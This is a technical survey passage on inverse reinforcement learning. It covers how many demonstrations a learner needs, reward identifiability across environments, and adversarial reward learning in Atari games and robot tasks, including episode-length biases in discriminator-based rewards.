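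The scoring penalised stopping too early or too late. In the gridworld and driving task, the Bayesian rule scored close to the maximum at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations there but often stopped too early. The validation rule was about as accurate as the Bayesian rule, with no statistically significant difference, but it needed more demonstrations because it could not learn from those it set aside. In the two continuous environments, the Bayesian rule needed far fewer demonstrations than either of the other rules.

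Those demonstrations came from randomly chosen states. When the learner instead asked about the state with the highest value-at-risk, it needed about 13 per cent fewer demonstrations, with no loss of accuracy.

Another test mixed in suboptimal demonstrations. The rule's decisions remained more than 95 per cent accurate until about 30 per cent were suboptimal. The rate of false alarms, where the learner stops although its regret is too high, passed 5 per cent sooner, when about 20 per cent were suboptimal. False alarms are the more dangerous error, since nobody supplies further demonstrations after the learner stops. The number of demonstrations the learner requested showed no clear trend as their quality fell.

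### Eleven people teach the learner

Trinh and colleagues then recruited 11 people on a university campus. Each taught the learner in six rounds, one for every combination of two environments and three stopping rules, without knowing which rule was running. In the gridworld, participants saw a colour-coded reward function. In the driving task, they chose their own weights for the lanes, collisions and a patch of dirt. Participants demonstrated one state-action pair at a time until the learner stopped, then rated its final policy from 1 to 5. The Bayesian rule used a regret threshold of 0.3.

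| | Bayesian rule | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states shown | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states shown | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The study found statistically significant differences in the share of states but not in ratings. It therefore shows that people had to do less work, but doesn't establish whether they liked the result better. With 11 participants, it could only have detected a large difference.

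The Bayesian rule needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations from these people than from the simulated demonstrator at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because people chose informative states, while the simulation chose states at random. That is plausible, since people change what they show when they mean to teach, but the study did not test it. On average, 14 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal in the gridworld and 8 per cent in the driving task, even though the drivers had chosen the reward function themselves.

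### How a confident stop can be wrong

Using the 961st figure instead of the 950th guards against an unlucky draw from the posterior. If the posterior itself is wrong, this doesn't help, and drawing more samples would only make the learner more confident in a wrong number. The posterior depends on the features, the prior and the value of β, which measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action.

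Suppose the learner's prior in the six-square grid limits the penalty for grey to between 1 and 3, with white at 1. After the walk from bottom right, crossing grey is at least as good as any other route from top right under every sampled reward. The calculated regret is zero at every percentile, so the learner stops after one demonstration. If grey's true penalty is 10, the learner incurs a total penalty 7 higher than necessary every time it starts from top right.

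A vaguer prior would avoid this mistake, but no prior is obviously neutral. Trinh and colleagues use a uniform prior over weight vectors of length 1. In the six-square grid, after the walk from bottom right, that prior gives the detour a 41 per cent chance of being the right move from top right. A prior that sets white's cost at 1 and makes any cost for grey from 1 to 10 equally likely gives it a 78 per cent chance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proved that the problem is general. A uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1, which Ramachandran and Amir had suggested, can make some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that treat all policies equally, but these depend on the environment and may not do so in a new one.

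A missing feature is harder to notice. If the demonstrator avoids a square because it is wet, but the features don't include wetness, no sampled reward penalises wet squares. The regret calculation then leaves out the loss from entering them, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

Setting β too high also causes false confidence. Brown and Niekum tested this with a demonstrator who took a random action 20 per cent of the time. The calculated limits were reliable with β between 1 and 10, but at β = 50 they were often below the true loss, because the learner treated random moves as deliberate choices. Systematic errors by the demonstrator cause further problems that no single value of β can fix.

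These dependencies also limit what the good simulation results show. In Brown and Niekum's tests with flawless demonstrators, the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that the learner used as its prior, and β was suitably high, so the tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The 11-person study is a little more demanding because the participants made real mistakes, but the learner still had the right features.

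### Worst-case theory

The Hoeffding bounds are upper bounds: they give a number of demonstrations that is certainly enough. A lower bound gives a number below which no method can succeed reliably. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved one of the minimax kind, which means that even the best possible method needs at least this many samples on the hardest problem of a given size. If the dynamics stay the same throughout the task, the bound is

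(1/512) · (H²SA/ε²) · (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in the task. ε is the permitted error in a reward that ranges from −1 to 1, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. If the dynamics can change from step to step, H² becomes H³ and 512 becomes 1,024. Metelli and colleagues also showed that sampling all states and actions uniformly comes within logarithmic factors of the bound, so neither result can be improved much.

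With 25 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence, the bound comes to about 57,000 samples. Each sample is a query to a simulator about where one action leads, not a human demonstration, and the main result assumes that the learner already knows the demonstrator's whole policy. The learner must also meet a strict standard by recovering the entire set of rewards that fit the policy. Every reward in the true set needs a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε for every state, action and step, and vice versa.

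One hard case in the proof shows where the number comes from. Every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that leads to the good state slightly more often. The demonstrator does not take that action, so any reward that fits the demonstrations must make it unattractive in some other way, and the learner has to identify it. This is like looking for one slightly biased coin among A coins, where halving the bias quadruples the number of flips needed. The number of steps matters because an error about where an action leads affects all the reward collected afterwards.

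A learner that only needs a good policy might require fewer samples. Metelli and colleagues show that recovering the rewards to within ε keeps the policy's loss within a multiple of Hε, but they leave open how many samples learning a good policy takes.

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure success by policies. Every reward that fits the demonstrator must have a counterpart in the estimated set whose best policy loses at most ε, and the reverse must also hold. Their upper bound grows with H⁵SA/ε². The power of H is higher largely because the loss is totalled over H steps, so the error allowed per step is ε/H. Replacing ε with ε/H in H³/ε² gives H⁵/ε².

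Lindner and colleagues' learner has no simulator to query, so it must travel to a state to find out about it. In their example, an adviser prefers treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that did not know how hard the paths were would conclude that the adviser preferred carrots. In simulations of a similar world with four paths, exploring with their method took about 10,800 samples to reach a regret of 0.4, compared with 17,800 for random wandering. A learner that could query any state directly needed about 1,900. In a small gridworld, every method needed fewer than 50, and how the learner explored made no difference. A regret of 1 on their scale means the worst possible policy, so 0.4 is a laxer standard than it would be on Trinh and colleagues' scale.

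Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to find only one reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. They also assume that the learner knows the policy and must estimate the dynamics. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with S² ln(SA)/b², where the margin b measures how clearly the demonstrator's actions can beat the alternatives under some suitably scaled reward. (They call this margin β, but it is unrelated to rationality.) When b is tiny, a slight error in the estimated dynamics can change which action looks best, and when b is zero, no finite number of samples is enough.

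For a problem with seven states, seven actions and a margin of 0.0032, S² ln(SA)/b² is about 19 million, even without the constants in the full formula. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) later derived lower bounds in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest grows with S ln S. A version that includes the margin gives about 370 samples for the seven-state problem, and the five IRL methods they tested succeeded less than half the time with sample sizes near or below the predicted bound. With bounds as far apart as 370 and 19 million, the number of samples such a problem needs is very uncertain.

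Of these more recent theoretical results, only Lazzati and Metelli's result counts recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrator is flawless, their learner can compute the average, under their prior, of the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour once the demonstrations cover every state the demonstrator ever reaches. That average gives 1 to the demonstrated action in each of those states and 0 to the other actions. If there are 25 such states and each has at least a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a trajectory, 63 trajectories are enough to cover them all with 95 per cent confidence.

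The answers for a world with 25 states and 4 actions therefore range from under ten to over a million:

| Source | One sample | Success | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | A trajectory | Loss of at most 0.1 in raw units, for any weights | 1,624,056 are enough |
| Metelli and colleagues | A query to a simulator | All rewards that fit, to within 0.1 | At least 57,000 in the hardest case |
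| Lazzati and Metelli | A trajectory | The exact average of the rewards that fit | 63 are enough |
| Komanduru and Honorio | An observed move | The right reward out of 25 candidates | With 7 or fewer, at least half of the attempts fail |
| Trinh and colleagues | One state and the right action | Confidence that regret is close to zero | 5 or 6 in typical cases |

Trinh and colleagues' number is the smallest partly because their learner is given the dynamics, has only four weights to infer, and can ignore uncertainty that would not change its policy. Their number is also an average over random grids, whereas Metelli and colleagues' figure is for the hardest problem of that size.

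The assumptions about the demonstrator can matter even more than the definition of success. Lazzati and Metelli also give a formula for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, where the learner must estimate how often the demonstrator picks each action. If the rarest action has a probability of 5 per cent and the permitted error is 0.1, the number of trajectories needed rises from 63 to about 62 million.

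## Why more demonstrations in one environment may not help

A simple example is a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, where a person can press "left" or "right". Each press moves them one square in that direction, unless a wall is in the way. The person always presses "right", even at C, where it does nothing. They might earn a point for each turn they begin on C, or for each press of "right". Both rewards predict the same presses, so a thousand recordings would leave the learner as uncertain about which reward is correct as one recording would.

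If the buttons are swapped so that "right" moves the person towards A, someone who earns points on C will switch to pressing "left", while someone who earns points for pressing "right" will keep pressing it and end up at A. A learner that inferred the wrong reward would press the wrong button in every square. Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule would not detect this error, because it calculates regret in the original corridor, where both rewards lead to the same behaviour.

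### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is a way of changing a reward function without changing the behaviour it leads to. Choose any number Φ(s), the potential, for each state. Then add to the reward for each move the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀). For example, the first move adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts Φ(s₁), which is discounted to γΦ(s₁). The remaining −Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the person does after the start, so the best policies stay the same, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

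In the corridor, potential shaping can turn one explanation, a reward for standing on C, into the other, a penalty for pressing "left". Suppose each turn that begins on C earns 1 point, and γ is 0.9. Acting well is worth 10 from C, 9 from B and 8.1 from A. If we use these values as the potentials, pressing "right" earns 0 in every square, while pressing "left" earns −0.81 at A, −1.71 at B and −0.9 at C.

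The learner fails if it stores these numbers in a table and reuses the table in the swapped corridor. The entry for "left" at B is −1.71 because that button used to lead to A. The button now leads to C, but the entry has not changed, so the learner presses "right" all the way to A. To correct the entry, the learner would need to know which part of the number came from a potential, and it cannot determine that from the recordings.

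Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. Their demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with one refinement called entropy regularisation: the demonstrator also gets a small bonus for keeping their choices varied. For any choice of one number v(s) per state, exactly one reward fits the policy:

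R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, T gives the probabilities of the next state, and λ is the temperature (corresponding to 1/β), which measures how random the demonstrator is. The corridor has six rewards to infer, one for each combination of square and button. The policy gives one independent number per square, which leaves three unknown. More recordings only make the estimate of π more exact. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π, which fits any behaviour because it is higher for whatever people do more often.

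A known deadline can sometimes resolve the ambiguity within a single environment. Suppose the person has three moves and nothing counts afterwards. On the last move, someone who earns points for starting a turn on C has no reason to prefer either button, but someone who earns points for pressing "right" still presses it. Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of evidence is enough to resolve the ambiguity in many deterministic environments, including this corridor. The learner must know the deadline, and the reward must stay the same until then.

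### The same reward in two environments

Recordings from the swapped corridor would also settle the question. The recordings from each environment fit a set of possible rewards, and the true reward must be in both sets. Cao and colleagues proved that if two environments differ in the right way, making them a "value-distinguishing" pair, they are enough to determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which never changes what anyone does.

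*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that one can run before collecting any demonstrations. Each state in each environment has one unknown v, so the two corridors have six. The test counts the independent equations that the two sets of dynamics provide (the rank of a matrix) and requires one fewer than the number of unknowns. The original and swapped corridors provide five, so they pass.

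Two people in the same corridor who differ only in patience would work just as well, because a patient person gives more weight to a reward on a distant square, while a point for pressing a button comes immediately. We could also assume that only squares carry rewards. One demonstrator would then be enough in this corridor, but the assumption rules out one of the two explanations from the start.

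Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, some ambiguity about the reward remains however many environments the learner sees. A sailor may love sunshine, but nothing they do affects the weather, so their choices cannot reveal that preference. This ambiguity is often harmless, because a preference about something no action can affect doesn't change which action is best. In a simulated grid with random wind, the reward remained ambiguous for any number of experts, but four experts, each accustomed to a different wind pattern, were enough to find the best policy for any other pattern.

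Knowing which features make up the reward can also help. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Two versions of the model provided 552 independent equations, fewer than the 799 the test required. But given that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the learner could recover the weights exactly.

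### How different is different enough?

These results assume that the learner knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that passing the rank test can be of little use when the learner has only recorded demonstrations.

In their example there are two states, and the expert likes one of them. In the first environment, the expert's actions have no effect on the next state, so the behaviour fits the true reward and its opposite equally well. In the second, one action slightly changes the odds of the next state. The pair of environments passes the test however small this effect is. But if the effect is small enough, a learner with a finite set of demonstrations could easily settle on the opposite reward. In a third environment where actions do control the next state,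 that learner will tend to leave the state the expert likes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Think of the rewards that fit one environment as a line, and those that fit another as a second line. The true reward is where they cross. With limited data both lines are blurred, and if they cross at a narrow angle, the blurred region where they overlap is long. (With more than two states the lines become higher-dimensional, and the measure is the "second principal angle". The first is always zero because every environment leaves the constant open.)

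They prove that the reward transfers to any environment with a loss proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), where θ is this angle. To get the same guarantee at 6 degrees as at 60, the learned reward must fit the experts about 91 times more closely. The number of demonstrations that guarantees this fit grows with the square of that figure, so it would be over 8,000 times as large. These are worst-case guarantees with very large constants, but experiments supported the general pattern. They gave their learner between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each of two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions reassigned.

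Demonstrations from a single environment can be enough if the reward will be used in a similar one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward inferred from one expert transfers with a small loss when the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If the learner can choose the environment, it can look for one that helps distinguish between the reward functions that still fit the demonstrations. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner samples reward functions from its posterior and picks the environment where its best policy would fall furthest short of optimal, on average across the samples. In one test, an expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the expert visited only one goal.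 By moving the walls between rounds, the learner located all three goals from six trajectories, two in each of three mazes.

In a maze with continuous movement, a learner given 50 demonstrations across ten chosen layouts scored 71 in layouts it had never seen, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level. It scored 53 when the layouts were picked at random and 52 when all 50 demonstrations came from one layout. Extra demonstrations in the single layout did not significantly improve the score. The benefit of choosing was less consistent on simulated robots. For one running robot, random choice did at least as well, and for a swimming robot, copying the expert's actions beat every method that inferred a reward.

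Kleine Buening and colleagues offered no guarantee of how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide one for a different rule for choosing environments. Their learner has a fixed list of environments that share one reward. It first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, as a warm-up. Once its reward estimate is good enough to guide the choice of environment, it requests demonstrations wherever the expected information gain is highest.

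### Information as curvature

Demonstrations give more information about a reward weight when a small change in the learner's estimate of it has a larger effect on the predicted behaviour. If the effect is large, the fit to the recordings quickly gets worse, so a graph of the misfit against the weight is a narrow valley, and a few demonstrations are enough to locate the bottom. The curvature of the graph measures how narrow the valley is. If the change has no effect on behaviour, the graph is flat, with zero curvature, and no number of demonstrations in that environment is enough to determine the weight. Potential shaping produces this flatness, and so do rewards for states that nobody can reach.

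When each action has only one possible outcome, the curvature depends on how much the change alters the total reward of each trajectory the demonstrator might produce. It equals β times the variance of those alterations. Suppose a demonstrator makes one choice between two goals, and the learner raises its estimate for the first goal by 1. If the demonstrator picks that goal half the time, the curvature is 0.25β. If they pick it 99 per cent of the time, the curvature is about 0.01β, so each demonstration provides 25 times less information. If a wall blocks the other goal, the curvature is zero.

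The curvatures from successive demonstrations add up. For each candidate environment, the learner compares the information a demonstration there would add about each weight, or combination of weights, with the information it already has. Adding 1 unit gives a ratio of 0.02 if the learner already has 50 units, but 2 if it has only 0.5. The basic rule picks the environment with the largest ratio. The experiments used a variant that takes all the ratios into account.

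Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss in any of the listed environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. Halving the loss therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas Abbeel and Ng's formula requires four times as many. The loss shrinks this fast because it depends on the square of the error in the weights, and that error shrinks as 1/√n. A small error in the weights thus barely changes how good the resulting policy is.

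For an environment outside the list, the loss has a second part that does not shrink with more demonstrations. It comes from components of the reward that matter in the new environment but have zero curvature in all the listed ones. For example, if every corridor on the list has its buttons the usual way round, the rule has no useful corridor to choose.

### Tests in simulated worlds

In the first experiments, each learner received 100 trajectories from ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, the choice of environment made no difference. When they were all about equally different, the active rule chose them almost equally often. The rule helped most when some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 new environments.

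| How the learner used its 100 trajectories | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, reward inferred | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, actions copied | 15.05 | 20.01 |

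On the uneven list, the active rule's loss was about a quarter lower than the earlier method's. The active rule also takes less computation, because the earlier method must solve for new policies in every candidate environment before each choice. The last two rows show that the reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than the copied actions.

The second set of experiments used 100 mazes of 49 squares, each with the same three goals. The active rule did as well with 20 trajectories as visiting each maze in turn did with 100, which is the source of the claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. That result is for the version with no warm-up, which the proof does not cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories.

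The theory doesn't explain these gains. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for the active rule is better than their guarantee for taking turns only when there are more environments than independent things to learn about the reward, and both sets of experiments had fewer environments than that. The proof also requires a far longer warm-up than they used. With their settings, meeting that requirement would take more than a hundred million rounds, and they allowed about 33.

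About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as uninformative, but the active rule often selected them. A simulated expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. A real person might give up and stand still, or keep trying the squares closest to a goal, and the learner would wrongly infer a preference from this.

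### What the method assumes

Every demonstrator in these experiments was a program that behaved exactly as the learner assumed. The reward also had a separate weight for every combination of state and action, so it was guaranteed to be a weighted sum of known features. This is practical with 49 squares and five actions, which need 245 weights, but larger problems require features that many states share. If one of those features were missing, the omission would go unnoticed, as it does with Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule.

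The learner also needs the correct value for the demonstrator's temperature. If the value is wrong, the learner infers a reward that is too large or too small by the same factor. Villin and colleagues show that the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 20 per cent error causes about four times as much loss as a 10 per cent error.

The paper treats this as one case of a more general result about misspecified experts, who act as if the reward were slightly different from the true one. The loss is then at most the usual 1/n term plus a term proportional to the expert's own loss, so the learned reward transfers roughly as well as the expert performs, and more demonstrations cannot improve on that. The proof covers only very small errors. With the settings from the experiments and reward weights of length 1, it would apply only if the learner knew the temperature to within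 about five parts in a million.

The result also requires the expert to act on the same mistaken reward in every environment. People may not do that, especially just after a change. Someone who has pressed "right" a thousand times may keep doing so for a while after the buttons swap. The learner would then infer that they like pressing "right", even though the new demonstration was meant to rule this out. Letting people practise first would help, but it takes more of their time.

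Finally, changing the environment must be easy compared with recording the expert. Villin and colleagues give the examples of a robotics lab that varies the weight or friction of objects and a driving simulator that varies road conditions. If each change takes a lot of work, the learner can record a batch of demonstrations before moving on, and up to a certain batch size the guarantee per demonstration is just as good. Choosing all the environments in advance is riskier. It worked fairly well in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than alternating between choosing an environment and recording the expert. Where nobody can rearrange the environment, as with a city's streets, Rolland and colleagues suggest observing the same person as conditions change over time. This works only if the person's goals stay the same and the changes happen to affect the right choices.

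## Learning rewards from eight game runs and eleven robot-hand runs

Villin and colleagues gave each situation in their mazes a separate reward weight, which is impractical for a video game or a robot hand because there are far too many situations. These tasks also come without a list of features, and the learner can discover the dynamics only by trial and error. For such tasks, researchers often train a neural network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, then use the network's output as the reward. A handful of demonstrations can be enough, but the reward may reflect accidental details of the recordings, and some of the learner's success may come from the reward formula instead of the recordings.

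### Using a discriminator as a reward

The network that tells the two apart is called a discriminator, and it is trained in a loop with the learner's policy. The policy, which is random at first, acts for a while. The discriminator then trains on a mixture of state-action pairs from the learner and the demonstrator, and outputs D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. Each of the learner's actions earns a reward that rises with D, and reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn more. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences. Ideally the loop ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the pairs apart and D is 0.5 everywhere.

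Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced this scheme in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Their aim was a good policy, and a discriminator that can only guess is not much use as a reward afterwards. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator a form that leaves a usable reward, f, behind:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

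Here π(a | s) is the learner's probability of taking action a in state s, which is already known, so training only has to adjust f. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator steers left 80 per cent of the time and the learner 20 per cent. If both reach the state equally often, the best D for "left" is 0.8, which makes exp(f) equal to 0.8, the demonstrator's probability. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. "Left" therefore gets a reward of 1.39 and "right" gets −1.39, so the learner steers left more often. Once it does so 80 per cent of the time, both rewards are zero.

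At that point f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. As Cao and colleagues' formula shows, such a reward can fit any behaviour, and it may not transfer to new dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The h terms can absorb a potential, leaving g, which depends only on the state, to carry over to a new environment. Their robot that learned to crawl on two legs used this type of reward.

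Adversarial methods need fewer demonstrations but far more practice. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can learn most of the standard simulated-robot tasks from 200 state-action pairs, taken from four trajectories. But it may need up to 25 million practice steps, which is impractical for most real robots. Their version, which reuses old experience, cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on average.

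### Eight runs of Catcher and Enduro

*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) was the first attempt to use this approach on video games. The researchers used eight trajectories per game from an expert program they had trained on the game's true score. Programs trained that way already outperformed people on 70 per cent of Atari games, but no method that had to infer the reward had reached human level on any of them.

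A large part of the difficulty comes from using pixels as input. The usual Atari input is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers. A simulated humanoid robot, one of the harder control tasks, has 376 input numbers. With as many inputs as Atari has, some accidental pattern will almost always separate eight recordings from everything else. For example, the background in the racing game Enduro changes colour over time. A discriminator might learn that the demonstrator takes a certain bend under an orange sky, and then give a low D to a learner who takes it equally well under a blue one.

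A discriminator that has memorised its recordings in this way classifies everything the learner does as fake. Good and bad actions then earn nearly the same reward, and the remaining differences are mostly noise, so the policy has no useful signal to learn from. Tucker and colleagues tested for this by running the discriminator on new play from the same expert. If it had learned only the features common to expert play, it should have misclassified about half of the new play as the learner's. A higher share meant that it had memorised the particular recordings.

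In games, a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing, so the reward jumps where a robot task's reward would usually change smoothly. Experts may also dodge an obstacle to the left in one recording and to the right in another. A crude reward learner that rates both directions about equally can produce a policy that moves a little in each direction and hits the obstacle.

Tucker and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to train the discriminator on more of the learner's behaviour. The original procedure used the latest stretch of play, here 1,024 steps, and an equal number of demonstrated steps. They also kept several earlier stretches, giving the discriminator a larger and more varied set to fit.

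They also normalised the reward by fixing its average and spread. Each round of discriminator training changes the reward's scale, so the policy's estimates of how good each situation is become out of date, and normalising was meant to reduce this drift. Fixing the average adds a constant to the reward at every step. This is harmless when all episodes last equally long, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. If an episode can end early, the constant changes how much reward a policy gains by surviving longer.

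The last remedy was to compress the images with an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short code and learns to redraw the image from it. Ordinary autoencoders tended to omit the ball in games such as Pong, because leaving out a few pixels barely affects the overall error. Tucker and colleagues built one that sorts each pixel into one of a few types, which suits games with few colours. They trained it on random play, so it needed no demonstrations. The discriminator received the code, but the policy still received the raw screen, because the learner could easily get more practice.

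In Catcher, a simple game where the player moves a paddle under falling blocks, the best versions played about as well as the expert. Most of the gain came from the larger training sets. The compressed code made no difference, perhaps because the screen is so simple. Every version's results varied widely from run to run.

In Enduro, the unmodified method scored zero, the same as random play. The improved versions scored a few points, compared with more than 400 for the expert. They had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. The compressed code greatly reduced memorisation, leaving less with 1,024 frames per round than raw pixels did with about 16,000. Yet the larger training sets improved the driving more, so memorisation cannot fully explain the low scores. The code may also have left out things that matter, since random driving rarely reaches the more demanding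 parts of the game.

### Twenty recordings, without the contest

Later methods did much better in Atari games by no longer training two networks against each other. *IQ-Learn* (2021) reports expert-level play in Space Invaders and near-expert play in Pong and Breakout with 20 expert demonstrations per game. GAIL's play was still close to random after a million steps.

The method learns the action values Q directly. Once Q is known, both the policy and the reward follow from formulas. The policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), and the reward for a move is the action's value minus the discounted value of the next state:

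r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

If an action is worth 10, the next state is worth 9 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the reward for that action must be 1.09. Calculating the reward from these values takes one step, whereas calculating values from rewards requires solving the whole task. Potential shaping still leaves the reward ambiguous, so a penalty on large rewards is used to select one solution. On a simulated hopping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

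A Bayesian method can now infer rewards from raw pixels too. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) infer a probability distribution over Q-values instead of a single estimate, and from it a distribution over rewards. They tested the method on two games with 20 recordings each. The table gives average game scores, and the maximum in Pong is 21.

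| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the actions | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| Bajgar and colleagues | 19.7 | 701 |

These scores are far better than Tucker and colleagues' results in Enduro, though the games are different. But simple copying comes within a point of the best score in Pong, so a high score there is little evidence about the inferred reward. In Space Invaders, IQ-Learn's advantage over copying is clearer than the Bayesian method's, which is only about one and a half times the statistical uncertainty.

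The Bayesian method predicted new expert play much better than copying did, because copying gave some of the expert's actions a very low probability. The Bayesian method avoids this partly because its formula moves the probabilities closer together when its estimates are uncertain. A stopping rule like Trinh and colleagues' would need this kind of uncertainty estimate in a pixel-based game.

Bajgar and colleagues also gave their learner a lot of help. Its prior assumed that screens with similar patches, or similar movement, have similar rewards, and they set the weight of each kind of similarity by hand for each game. They also gave the learner the demonstrator's exact level of randomness. In gridworld tests without this information, assuming a slightly less reliable demonstrator than the real one did less harm than assuming a more reliable one.

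All these Atari demonstrators were trained programs. Tucker and colleagues mention that copying from an earlier collection of human Atari play worked poorly, so the Pong result may depend heavily on how consistently a program plays.

### Rewards that depend on how long an episode lasts

A learner can also do well or badly for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues showed that each of the several ways to turn D into a reward has its own bias about episode length. Most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, so an agent that expects positive rewards gains by prolonging the episode, and one that expects negative rewards gains by ending it.

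| Reward formula | Sign | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Making the episode last |
| log D | Never positive | Ending it early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Ending it early, at the start of training |

Their example has two squares and a goal. The demonstrator walks from square 1 to square 2 and on to the goal. The learner does the same but goes back to square 1 once on the way. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of each walker's steps, so the discriminator's output, D, is 1/2. The step into the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3. The demonstrator never steps back, so D is 0 for that step. With the reward −log(1 − D), these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the direct walk is worth 1.78 and the walk with a detour is worth 2.44. Pacing between the squares forever would be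 worth about 35. The discriminator correctly identifies the step back as something the demonstrator never does, but the formula can't give it a negative reward.

The formula log D has the opposite problem. Suppose the task is to keep a robot walking, and the learner already walks exactly like the demonstrator. D is then 0.5, so the reward is −0.69 per step, or −69 over 100 steps. If the robot instead falls over after ten steps that the discriminator easily classifies as fake (D = 0.01), the total is only −46, so falling over earns the higher reward.

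The reward formula log D − log(1 − D) gives zero when the learner and demonstrator match. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the demonstrator, so most rewards are negative, and the learner may learn to end the episode before it learns anything else.

Kostrikov and colleagues then left the discriminator untrained, so that it output 0.5 for every input, and used −log(1 − D) as the reward for a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends when it falls. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score from four demonstrations on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that the learner has inferred the demonstrator's goal.

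More demonstrations do not remove the bias. In another test, people wearing virtual-reality headsets steered a simulated robot arm to touch or push blocks, tasks that a good demonstration completes quickly. Even with 600 of these demonstrations, the learner failed completely when it used the always-positive formula.

The remedy is to let the discriminator judge the ending as well. Kostrikov and colleagues add an "absorbing state", which the walker enters when the episode ends and never leaves. An extra input tells the discriminator when the walker is there, and the state gets a learned reward like any other. The value of the last real step becomes

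r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …,

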